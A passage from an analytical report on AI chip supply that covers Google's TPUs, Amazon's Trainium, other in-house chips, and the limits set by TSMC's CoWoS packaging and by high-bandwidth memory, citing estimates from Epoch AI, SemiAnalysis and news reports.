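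The comparison somewhat overstates the TPU's cost advantage. Nvidia's price covers the chip's architecture and software, while Google employs its own engineers for both. The GB200 price also includes some server parts, whereas the TPU price covers only the chip module. *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a narrower gap, based on Google's claim that an Ironwood chip costs it roughly 44% less to own and run than a GB200. The same article cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that TPUs reach about 90% of their rated speed on language models, compared with 70% to 80% for GPUs. If so, the TPU's advantage would be larger, but software and the choice of model greatly affect such figures.

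Google's customers don't necessarily get the price that Google pays. Google rents out the older TPU v6e for 2.70 dollars an hour on demand. Epoch AI estimates that Google bought these chips for about 4,100 dollars each, which a customer paying the full rate would spend on rent in about nine weeks. The rent also has to cover servers, networking, electricity, buildings and idle time, and large customers probably negotiate discounts. Even so, Google could charge much less than the owners of Nvidia chips and still make a profit.

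### From internal chip to product

For years, companies outside Google could use TPUs only by renting them through its cloud service. Ironwood is the first TPU they can also buy, according to SemiAnalysis. The main customer is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic will buy about 400,000 and rent about 600,000. In December, Tan named Anthropic as the buyer behind a $10 billion TPU order (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

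Later agreements give capacity in gigawatts of electrical power rather than in chips. (A million Ironwoods take a little over one gigawatt.) Anthropic's planned capacity has grown quickly:

| Date of statement | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1 GW | more than 3 GW | – |
| April 2026 | 1 GW | about 3.5 GW, starting in 2027 | – |
| September 2026 | 1 GW of Ironwood | 5 GW of TPU 8i | possibly 10 GW more |

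The first row comes from Tan's remarks in SiliconANGLE (2026), and the second from a company filing summarised in *Broadcom to Supply 3.5GW Google TPU Compute for Anthropic Starting 2027*. In the same month, Broadcom signed an agreement with Google, running to 2031, to develop and supply further generations of TPUs. The September figures come from CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Apart from the first gigawatt, all of this capacity is still to be built.

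Tan expects Anthropic to overtake Google as Broadcom's largest buyer of custom chips in 2027. That wouldn't necessarily mean Anthropic gets more TPUs than Google, because Google will also get some from MediaTek.

Anthropic can't pay for all this out of its current income, and Broadcom is helping to finance it. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone are working with Broadcom to fund more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028, and completed the first $35 billion tranche in June. Broadcom will also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing (reported in Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). Anthropic warns in the filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest. At its maximum, the loan would equal more than a third of the AI revenue Broadcom expects in its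 2027 fiscal year, so Anthropic's orders are weaker evidence of demand than orders a customer could pay for in cash.

Google also has outside TPU customers other than Anthropic. Alphabet, its parent company, reports nearly 100 TPU customers, and Meta entered talks in February 2026 about TPU deployments worth several billion dollars. Google first reported revenue from direct hardware sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hart. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that sales of complete TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the cloud division's 103% growth in the third quarter.

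Software is the main difficulty for new customers. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, which for years worked much better on Nvidia's chips than on TPUs. In April 2026 Google released a preview of PyTorch that runs directly on TPUs. SemiAnalysis expects the TPU software available to outsiders to mature quickly because Google has decades of software experience.

### How many TPUs Broadcom ships

Google doesn't publish the number of TPUs it receives, so Epoch AI works backwards from Broadcom's revenue:

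$$\text{TPUs} = \frac{\text{AI revenue} \times \text{custom-chip share} \times \text{TPU share}}{\text{average price}}$$

In the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 2 August, Broadcom had AI revenue of 16.7 billion dollars, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Custom chips brought in 12.2 billion dollars, or 73% of the total, and networking equipment brought in the rest. HSBC forecast that Google would account for 78% of custom-chip revenue in 2026. If TPUs made up that share in this quarter and each cost 12,000 dollars, the formula gives about 790,000 chips.

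Epoch AI's own estimate is very close to this. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, put third-quarter shipments at about 800,000 TPUs, 65% more than in the quarter before. Measured in H100-equivalents, shipments doubled to 2 million, because Broadcom was shipping more powerful chips. The quarter is probably Broadcom's fiscal one, since the company hadn't reported on any later period when the estimate came out on 4 November. (Epoch AI's main database converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters, so its figures there may differ.)

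The price is a large source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's range of 9,800 to 14,700 dollars for Ironwood would change the calculation above to between 650,000 and 970,000 chips. One research firm put the price as low as 8,000 dollars. The mix of generations matters even more for computing power. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about when Google had switched from one TPU to the next. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that this raised its estimate of total TPU computing capacity by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%. The estimates also leave out TPUs that MediaTek supplies, and they include some chips that Broadcom has shipped but that aren't yet running.

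Epoch AI estimates, though, that at the end of 2025 Google owned more AI compute than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, and that TPUs accounted for its lead.

Forecasts of TPU shipments vary widely for 2027. Peddie forecasts about 4 million TPUs for 2026 and 5 million for 2027, while The Next Web reports 4.3 million and 10 million, figures it attributes to Google. Broadcom expects its AI revenue to double to about 115 billion dollars in fiscal 2027 and double again to 230 billion in 2028. Tan said Broadcom had secured the supply for both years and that demand for 2027 was higher still. But Broadcom doesn't provide the memory for its customers' systems, and Tan warned that memory shortages and unfinished data centres could delay the use of chips it has already shipped.

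## Amazon's Trainium and the chips of Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Amazon started designing its own chips after it bought the Israeli start-up Annapurna Labs in 2015, according to the investment newsletter UncoverAlpha (2025). Annapurna designs three main products for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division: Graviton, an ordinary server processor; Nitro, a network card; and Trainium, an AI chip. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) write in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* that Amazon has the longest and broadest history of custom data-centre chips, but that it lagged in AI for a long time.

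Outside partners such as Marvell and Alchip help turn Annapurna's designs into chips that TSMC can make. Marvell sells packaging and input/output technology to cloud companies that want their own chips, as The Next Platform's *Trainium* describes.

### Trainium2 and Trainium3

Amazon released Trainium3 in December 2025. The table's Trainium3 figures come from AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). Most of the Trainium2 figures are derived from the improvements Amazon advertises.

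| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|
| Process node | 5-nanometre family | 3-nanometre family |
| HBM capacity | 96 GB | 144 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | about 1.3 quadrillion | 2.52 quadrillion |
| H100-equivalents per chip | about 0.65 | about 1.27 |
| Most chips in one directly linked system | 64 | 144 |

Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) advertises 4.4 times the computing performance of the previous system. Each chip is only about twice as fast, and the rest of the gain comes from linking 2.25 times as many.

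Amazon has also changed how the chips are linked. SemiAnalysis describes two versions of Trainium2, one with 16 chips in a 4-by-4 torus and one with 64 chips in a 4-by-4-by-4 torus. In the larger version, a message can take up to six hops. Trainium3 instead connects its chips through switches, so any chip can reach any other without going through a third. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* gives mixture-of-experts models and token-by-token generation as the reasons for the change. Google dropped the torus in its TPU 8i for much the same reasons.

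The same documentation lists identical peak arithmetic speeds for Trainium3 in 4-bit and 8-bit formats, whereas Nvidia's recent chips are faster in the 4-bit format.

### Why a weaker chip can be cheaper to use

Trainium2 is much less powerful than the Nvidia chips Amazon was buying at the same time. According to *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (2025), an analysis by SemiAnalysis, each GPU in a GB200 system has 3.85 times the 16-bit arithmetic speed of a Trainium2 and 2.75 times the memory bandwidth. But a cloud company can install more chips, so Amazon cares about the total cost of the work, including power, networking and buildings.

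If one of Nvidia's GPUs cost 100 units to own and run and a Trainium2 cost 30, Amazon would pay 82.5 for the 2.75 Trainium2 chips needed to match the GPU's bandwidth, a saving of 17.5%. It would pay 115.5 for the 3.85 chips needed to match the GPU's arithmetic speed. At these invented prices, Trainium2 is cheaper for decode and more expensive for prefill. SemiAnalysis finds Trainium2 highly competitive on cost per unit of bandwidth, and argues that this suits Anthropic because its reinforcement learning depends more on bandwidth than on arithmetic. That conclusion relies on SemiAnalysis' own cost model, and the article includes no measurements to support the claim about Anthropic's workload.

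In an April 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that Trainium2 had about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, and that Trainium3 improved on Trainium2 by another 30% to 40%. Amazon sets the rental prices of both Trainium and the GPUs in its cloud, so these figures partly reflect how much profit it chooses to take on each. Jassy also expected Trainium to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending once deployed at scale. Much of that saving is presumably the margin that Amazon would otherwise pay Nvidia.

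Even if Trainium3 saves money, it needs at least about as much scarce memory for the same computing power as Nvidia's recent chips. It has 57 gigabytes of HBM for every quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with about 36 for Nvidia's B200. The later B300, with 288 gigabytes per chip, has about the same ratio as Trainium3. When HBM supply limits how many chips can be made, giving HBM to Trainium3 instead of Nvidia therefore doesn't increase the world's total of H100-equivalents, and may reduce it.

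### A training chip that mostly serves users

Despite its name, Trainium runs most of the inference on Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use models from Anthropic and other companies, according to Jassy's letter. Millward (2026) reports in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* that inference brings in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue.

Amazon used to have separate lines of chips for the two jobs, Trainium for training and Inferentia for inference. Large language models made that division less useful. A model too big for one chip needs plenty of HBM and fast links between chips even for inference, and training chips already have both. Using one design also lets Amazon move chips between training and inference as demand changes. Amazon also plans to offer Cerebras' systems through Bedrock for customers who want the fastest possible answers.

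### Anthropic and the Indiana site

Anthropic is Trainium's most important user. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to 4 billion dollars in the company, and Anthropic committed the following March to using Trainium and Inferentia, according to SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence*. Amazon invested another 4 billion dollars in November 2024, when Anthropic named AWS its primary training partner. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic is heavily involved in all Trainium design decisions, which gives it some of the benefits of an in-house chip without having its own chip division.

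Amazon built Project Rainier, a cluster of Trainium2 chips, for Anthropic. Its main site is near New Carlisle, Indiana, and AWS announced in October 2025 that the project was running with nearly 500,000 chips. That is about 325,000 H100-equivalents. Jassy told investors that autumn that Rainier was building Trainium's credibility with other customers, according to The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators*.

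By early 2026, Amazon had received 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. They are equivalent to roughly 900,000 H100s, less than half of the TPU capacity that Broadcom shipped in one quarter later that year.

Amazon (2026) reported in its first-quarter results that Anthropic would secure up to 5 gigawatts of current and future Trainium chips, and that OpenAI would use about 2 gigawatts, starting in 2027. In return, Anthropic reportedly pledged to spend more than 100 billion dollars on AWS over ten years. Both customers have other options. Anthropic, for example, also uses TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic, so it is partly financing its own largest customer.

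Amazon received more than 2.1 million AI chips in the year before those results, over half of them Trainium. In October, Jassy said that AWS was installing an AI chip of some kind about every 14 seconds, which works out to 2.25 million a year. Amazon is therefore adding chips at about the same rate as before, so most of the growth in its computing power must come from the newer chips being faster.

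### What the 25 billion dollars includes

In July 2026, Amazon (2026) announced that its chips business had passed an annual run rate of 25 billion dollars, which is revenue from a recent period extended to a full year. Amazon didn't specify which chips it counted, but three months earlier it had defined the business as Graviton, Trainium and Nitro together. So the figure covers ordinary server processors and network cards as well as AI chips. Amazon doesn't publish a figure for Trainium alone.

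The definition also makes growth hard to judge. At the beginning of 2026, Amazon reported more than $10 billion for Trainium and Graviton. Its April figure of more than $20 billion included Nitro as well, so the business may not have doubled in three months.

The 25 billion dollars is also not directly comparable with Broadcom's or Nvidia's sales, because a company that sells a chip records the whole price at once, while Amazon collects rent over the chip's life of five or six years. Jassy estimated in April that the chips business would have a run rate of about 50 billion dollars, instead of 20 billion, if it sold its year's output to AWS and others.

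### Selling Trainium outside AWS

Amazon has so far kept Trainium in its own data centres. *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Jassy spoke of a "real chance" of selling it to data centres that Amazon doesn't operate. In October he announced that outside sales would begin in late 2027. *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that Amazon named no buyer, price, volume or chip generation. Jassy had written in April that Trainium4 was about 18 months from broad availability, so the first outside buyers could choose between Trainium3 and Trainium4.

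Jassy expects Amazon to earn more revenue and cash from a chip over its life by renting it out than by selling it. A sale brings the money in sooner, though, and heavy investment had pushed Amazon's free cash flow to minus 42.4 billion dollars over the year to September (Amazon, 2026). Amazon has also released TorchNeuron, open-source software that outside buyers would need, which is meant to run existing PyTorch programs on Trainium without rewriting.

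Selling Trainium chips to other companies wouldn't by itself increase the supply. Jassy told investors that advanced chip companies share one manufacturer and that "everybody gets an allocation". Amazon can't rent out the chips it sells, and AWS already has a $578 billion backlog of orders. Amazon plans to review the balance between renting and selling roughly once a year.

### Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

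Three other large buyers of Nvidia's chips have programmes at earlier stages or with narrower aims.

| | Main purpose | TSMC node | Stage | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Maia 200 | Inference for language models | 3 nm | In use since January 2026 | Not disclosed at launch |
| Meta's second-generation MTIA | Ranking posts and advertisements | 5 nm | In wide use | Hundreds of thousands, counting all MTIA chips, by March 2026 |
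| OpenAI's chip with Broadcom | Mainly inference for its own models | 3 nm, according to Reuters | First racks planned for late 2026 | 10 GW planned by the end of 2029 |

Microsoft introduced its first AI chip, the 5-nanometre Maia 100, in November 2023 and used it only on a small scale. The Information reported in June 2025 that mass production of its successor, the Maia 200, had slipped by at least six months, into 2026, because of design changes and staff departures. Some of the changes, requested by OpenAI, made the chip unstable in simulations. The finished Maia 200 had strong specifications, with 216 gigabytes of HBM, 7 terabytes per second of bandwidth and more than 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. Microsoft claimed 30% better performance per dollar than its newest existing hardware.

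Reuters later reported that Meta cancelled an early inference chip after a disappointing small-scale test and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in 2022 instead. Meta then concentrated on the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. These models need a lot of memory but relatively little arithmetic, so Meta's second-generation MTIA chip uses cheap LPDDR memory, the kind found in phones, instead of HBM. In March 2026 Meta presented four further chips, some of them for language models. It was negotiating to use Google's TPUs that winter, so it evidently didn't expect MTIA to meet all its needs.

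OpenAI and Broadcom announced a partnership in October 2025 to deploy ten gigawatts of chips. That much power would supply around nine million chips if each drew as much electricity as Google's Ironwood, which would make the programme one of the largest in the world. The plan is weak evidence of how many chips OpenAI will get, because it is for the company's first chip.

### The price of a first chip

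Reuters reported in February 2025, citing industry sources, that designing one version of a chip for a large programme could cost 500 million dollars, and that the necessary software and surrounding hardware could double that. A billion dollars adds 100,000 dollars to the cost of each chip if the company makes 10,000 of them, but only 1,000 dollars if it makes a million.

Epoch AI's estimates for the B200 give a rough break-even point. An equally good chip bought at Broadcom's margin would cost about 16,000 dollars instead of 37,500, so the company would recover a billion dollars after buying about 47,000 of them. If the chip were only half as fast, the company would need two, for 32,000 dollars, to replace each B200, and would have to buy about 360,000 to break even. A delay can have the same effect, because Nvidia may have doubled its performance for the same price by the time the in-house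 chip arrives.

A company that designs its own chip also has to develop the software for it. Engineers need a compiler, which translates AI programs into the chip's instructions, and fast routines for the most common operations. They also need tools for finding errors across thousands of linked chips. Nvidia's customers get all of this with the GPU. A company can reduce the work by supporting only a few models, as Google did with its first TPU and Meta did with MTIA, but this makes the chip useless to most other customers.

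The company also has to reserve manufacturing capacity before it knows that the chip works. After engineers send the final design to TSMC, the first samples take about six months to arrive, and a serious fault means correcting the design and waiting again. If the company tests the samples before ordering wafers, packaging and memory, it joins the back of the queue in a shortage. If it orders early and the chip fails, it has paid for capacity it can't use. Nvidia faces less of this risk because it sells several chips and can move capacity from one to another. The effect on total supply depends largely on whether TSMC can fill the empty slots with another customer's chips in time.

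### What the large programmes have in common

SemiAnalysis argues that winning a few very large customers matters more to a cloud company's chip business than having advanced software. Amazon's experience supports this. In October 2025, Amazon CEO Andy Jassy said that a small number of very large customers were using Trainium2, according to Constellation Research. Anthropic could afford to have its own engineers adapt its models to the chip, which most smaller customers can't.

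Microsoft is a counterexample because its own chips remained a minor part of its fleet even though it had OpenAI as a customer. OpenAI's entire cloud spending of more than 10 billion dollars still went to Microsoft in mid-2025, but its models ran on Nvidia GPUs, and Microsoft had no proven chip to move them to. A large customer therefore helps only if a big share of the customer's work moves to the new chip. Google and Meta could arrange this by starting with their own services, and Amazon did it through its partnership with Anthropic.

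Experience matters too. Google is on its eighth generation of TPUs, and Annapurna had designed several other chips for Amazon before Trainium2. OpenAI has more than enough work to use a chip of its own, but no earlier generation to learn from. It has reserved Trainium and Cerebras capacity, so it will have alternatives to Nvidia even if its own chip is late.

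## The shortage of advanced packaging

TSMC packages Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips on its CoWoS lines. Those lines were the main limit on AI chip production from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Whether they still are is disputed.

### How TSMC assembles a package

TSMC starts with a blank silicon wafer and builds layers of copper wiring on it. It also makes vertical connections that run down into the silicon and will carry power and signals to the board underneath. The wafer has no transistors, and its wiring is much coarser than a processor's, so this step doesn't need EUV tools. Each package will get one piece of this wafer as its interposer.

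Machines then place finished logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on the interposers and attach them with thousands of tiny solder bumps. This is the "chip-on-wafer" part of the name. TSMC fills the gaps with resin, grinds down the back of the wafer until the vertical connections reach the surface, and cuts the wafer into modules. Finally, it mounts each module on a substrate, an organic board with coarser wiring that connects the package to the server.

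CoWoS-S, the older version of the process, uses a single piece of silicon as the interposer. TPUs, Trainium chips and Nvidia's H100 use this version. For its larger Blackwell GPUs, Nvidia uses CoWoS-L, in which small pieces of silicon carry the dense wiring between neighbouring dies and an organic material fills the rest. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges about $12,000 for a CoWoS-S wafer and $17,000 for a CoWoS-L wafer. CoWoS-L had poor yields until a design change largely solved the problem in late 2024. By May 2026, CoWoS yields had passed 98%, as Chen reported in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026). Better yields can therefore add little to output, so TSMC needs more equipment to package more wafers.

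### Why wafers are a poor count of chips

The industry measures packaging capacity in wafers per month, but the number of packages on a wafer depends on their size. About 29 packages like the H100's fit on one wafer. A package like the B200's, with two 800-square-millimetre dies and eight HBM stacks, needs at least 2,568 square millimetres of interposer, so only 14 fit on a wafer. If TSMC doubled its wafer capacity while all its customers switched from the smaller package to the larger one, it would produce slightly fewer packages than before.

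Computing power would still grow. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so a wafer of B200s provides about 35 H100-equivalents, compared with 29 for a wafer of H100s. Computing power would therefore grow slightly faster than the number of wafers, even though the number of chips would grow much more slowly.

TSMC is developing much larger packages, with 9 and 14 times the area of a lithography exposure field, according to *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026), a report on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu. A square interposer with the area of nine fields would be 88 mm on each side. Only five would fit on a round 300 mm wafer, leaving almost half of it unused. Larger packages with more HBM also reduce the hourly output of the packaging machines and take longer to test, according to the same report.

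Rectangular panels waste less space at the edges. A square panel 300 mm on each side has only 27% more area than the wafer, but it would hold nine of these interposers instead of five. TSMC is speeding up work on CoPoS, a panel-based successor to CoWoS (Chen, *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS*, 2026), probably in part for this reason.

### How Epoch AI estimates packaging use

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI estimates the total supply and, separately, how much of it Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon use.

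The calculation starts from the number of chips of each type that a company sells per quarter, which Epoch AI derives largely from revenue. Packaging happens about eight weeks before a sale, so Epoch AI counts two thirds of the chips sold in a quarter as packaged in the previous quarter. For example, if a company sells 300,000 chips in spring and 450,000 in summer, its spring packaging covers a third of the spring chips (100,000) and two thirds of the summer chips (300,000), or 400,000 in total.

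Epoch AI then adds chips that have taken up packaging capacity but haven't been sold. Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates the share that belongs to AI chips, divides it by the manufacturing cost per chip, and assumes that about 70% of unfinished chips had reached packaging. It also counts 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that Nvidia made for China but couldn't sell after the US restricted exports in April 2025. Google's and Amazon's unfinished chips are held by their manufacturing partners, so Epoch AI estimates their number by working backwards from projected sales in early 2026.

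Epoch AI then divides the number of chips by the packages per wafer and the packaging yield to get the number of wafers each company used, and compares this with TSMC's total capacity. It estimates the total from industry reports of capacity at the end of each year, assuming steady growth in between. With 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025, the average for 2025 is 53,750 a month, or 645,000 for the year.

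Since most of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI gives each a range and repeats the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random. It reports the median result and the range that contains 90% of the results.

### Two estimates of the share

In this quarterly model, the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year, as TSMC added capacity. It averaged about 87% for 2025, while Epoch AI's annual estimate was over 90%.

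Most of the difference probably comes from timing. Epoch AI's annual estimate compares the chips of 2025 with packaging capacity about eight weeks earlier, when TSMC had less of it, and so divides by roughly 600,000 wafers instead of 645,000. In the quarterly model, the four companies used about 560,000 wafers in 2025. Dividing that by 600,000 gives 93%. (The match is only approximate, because the two estimates also treat unfinished chips differently.)

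The capacity figures are a larger source of error. The lowest reported values for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 imply that TSMC could package 600,000 wafers in 2025, while the highest imply 690,000. The same 560,000 wafers would therefore be between 81% and 93% of capacity. Estimates for single quarters are even less certain because they depend on exactly when each chip was packaged.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the 16% not included in the 84% share covers companies Epoch doesn't track, such as Microsoft and Meta, as well as unused capacity and errors in the model. If the untracked companies used all of it, the lines were full. Stocks of CoWoS-S reportedly built up in mid-2025, which is better evidence that the shortage eased. CoWoS-L was still scarce then, so packaging was probably a smaller problem for Google and Amazon than for Nvidia.

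JP Morgan estimated that AMD used 52,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 55,000. For Google, JP Morgan estimated 96,000 wafers and Epoch AI 81,000, but JP Morgan's figure covers all of Broadcom's orders and may include chips for other customers.

Epoch AI's data also allow a rough comparison of the computing power Amazon and Nvidia get from each packaging wafer. Subtracting the wafers of Nvidia, AMD and Google from the total leaves about 48,000 for Amazon in 2025. Epoch AI's sales figures and its eight-week rule imply that TSMC packaged around 1.2 million Trainium2 chips that year. That is 25 chips per wafer, or about 16 H100-equivalents, less than half of what a wafer of B200s can provide. So while packaging was the binding constraint, each wafer used for Trainium2 instead of the B200 lowered the world's total of H100-equivalents. The loss for inference was smaller,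 because a wafer of either chip carries about the same amount of HBM. Trainium3 is about twice as fast as Trainium2, which would close most of the gap if its package is no larger.

### Capacity from 2023 to 2028

The table shows TSMC's reported CoWoS capacity at the end of each year, with plans from 2026 on.

| End of year | Wafers per month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
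| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 | about 130,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2027 | about 200,000 | 1.5-fold |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 1.3-fold |

The figures up to 2025 are the ones Epoch AI uses. Those for 2026 and 2027 come from 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese finance site's summary of reporting by the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES. The 2028 figure is from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of another Taiwanese report. TSMC hasn't confirmed any of these numbers, and several of the reports rely on the same equipment suppliers.

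Planned capacity has tended to rise. TSMC originally intended to reach 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI still assumes 90,000 to 110,000 in its model. For 2027, the Chinese summary describes 200,000 as a low estimate and reports that optimists expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of the year, which would mean reaching the 2028 figure up to a year early.

There are also reasons to expect delays. In July 2026 TSMC still hadn't decided how to divide its equipment orders among suppliers, and delivery took at least seven to nine months, as Chen reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). A machine ordered in August would arrive between March and May 2027, and TSMC would then have to install and test it. A new packaging plant takes three years to reach full output, according to HardverFokusz.hu, so most of the 2027 capacity has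 to come from buildings that were already under construction in 2026, where contractors were working around the clock.

### Did packaging stop being the main limit?

Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the packaging bottleneck had eased during 2025 and that memory had become the bottleneck instead. By the end of 2025, the same four designers were taking nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

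Two months later, however, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" on the company's 16 July earnings call, as Wang reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026). Wei's comments also suggested that the shortage had somewhat held back customers' growth, according to Liu's *TSMC welcomes EMIB relief as MediaTek pressure eases* (2026). CoWoS was still in short supply in September, as were 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre wafers, Chen reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026).

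Epoch AI's data end in 2025, so packaging may have become scarcer again since then. 许 reports in *报道：台积电拟上调先进封装价格10%-20%，英伟达、AMD成本承压*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that demand has spread from GPUs to custom AI chips and ordinary server processors. Larger packages also use more wafers per chip.

Both accounts could also be right. Suppose there is enough memory for 100,000 chips a month and enough packaging capacity for 105,000. The packaging lines are then 95% full, and a customer who wants many more slots can't get them. But extra packaging wouldn't raise total output, because there would be no memory for the additional chips. A company can still be short of packaging if it has secured plenty of memory but its competitors hold the packaging slots.

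Wei had some reason to emphasise the shortage, since analysts were asking about competition from Intel, and a company with full lines loses little when some customers go elsewhere. But it was unflattering to admit that TSMC was holding its customers back, so his statement is fairly good evidence that packaging limited some of them in 2026. It doesn't show whether packaging or memory limited the total supply of AI compute.

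Prices give some further evidence of the shortage. In June, Wei told shareholders that TSMC would keep its prices stable and would be unable to meet demand for a long time, as Morales reported in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’* (2026). In October, Taiwanese media reported that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%. TSMC hadn't confirmed this, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported that other packaging and testing companies were preparing increases of 10% to 20%, which suggests that the shortage extended beyond TSMC. Some of the increase may just cover higher costs, since the machines finish fewer packages per hour when the packages are larger.

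A 20% price increase would do little to reduce demand. It would add 3,400 dollars to the price of a 17,000-dollar CoWoS-L wafer, or about 240 dollars for each of its 14 packages, which is less than 1% of the price of a B200. TSMC would still have to allocate capacity among its customers.

### Outside packaging firms and Intel's EMIB

Customers who can't get enough CoWoS capacity from TSMC have started to look elsewhere. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Nvidia and large cloud companies are turning to Amkor, an American company that packages and tests chips for others, and to UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes less advanced chips. Because interposers have no transistors and relatively coarse wiring, a foundry like UMC can make them on older equipment. A packaging company can then attach the dies and mount the module on its substrate.

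TSMC is also outsourcing parts of the process. In October 2026 it signed a five-year, 2-billion-dollar agreement with the American foundry GlobalFoundries, which will make silicon interposers in New York state from the first half of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (2026). The agreement averages 400 million dollars a year, which is small compared with the 8.3 billion dollars that the four big designers spent on CoWoS in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, though it leaves room for expansion. The interposers are for CoWoS-S, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos chipgyártási alkut kötött a GF és a TSMC* (2026), so they won't directly help with chips that need CoWoS-L.

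According to the same report, Amkor, SK Hynix and Micron are bringing packaging and memory assembly to the United States. Wafers made at TSMC's Arizona factory may otherwise have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Local packaging would make the supply chain less dependent on Taiwan even if it didn't increase total packaging capacity.

Intel offers an alternative called EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge). It embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate, under the edges where two dies meet, instead of putting all the dies on one large interposer. The bridges use far less silicon than a full interposer, and the size of a round wafer no longer limits the size of the package. But a chip designed for CoWoS can't move to EMIB unchanged, because the connections on its dies have to line up with the bridges. The designer has to plan for EMIB early or redo part of the layout, and then test the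 new package. EMIB is therefore more useful for the next generation of chips than for relieving a shortage within a few months.

Wei said in July that TSMC would welcome more competitors in packaging, and rejected the idea that EMIB threatens its business, according to Chen's *C.C. Wei on EMIB, memory envy* (2026). Most chips that Intel packages for AI companies would still contain TSMC's logic dies, so Wei argued on the second-quarter earnings call that additional packaging from competitors would help TSMC sell more wafers, according to a Chinese summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). It's unclear how many packages Intel, Amkor and UMC can supply, and each one would still need HBM.

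## The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM from DRAM, the working memory that phones, computers and servers also use. Each bit of HBM takes up much more wafer area than a bit of ordinary DRAM, so a boom in AI chips can leave phone makers short of memory even though they don't buy HBM.

### How memory makers build a stack

To make HBM, the manufacturer etches thousands of narrow holes into each DRAM die and fills them with copper. It then grinds the back of the wafer until the copper reaches the surface, which thins the wafer from about three quarters of a millimetre to a few hundredths. It stacks 8 or 12 of these dies on a base die and joins the copper columns. The base die manages the data moving to and from the processor. Samsung makes the base die for HBM4, the newest generation, on its 4-nanometre foundry process, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년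 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*, a Korean report on the company's October earnings call.

The columns allow a very wide connection. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says an HBM4 stack transfers 2,048 bits at a time, about ten billion times a second, or roughly 2.5 terabytes per second. By his figures, ordinary DRAM along the same length of the processor's edge transfers 64 or 128 bits at a time and reaches 64 to 128 gigabytes per second, which is 20 to 40 times slower.

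The interviewer suggested that AI agents working unattended for hours could run on ordinary DRAM, since nobody is waiting for each word. Patel replied that AI companies could already offer much cheaper, slower services on their existing chips but don't, because the most valuable work is usually urgent.

### Three or four times the wafer area

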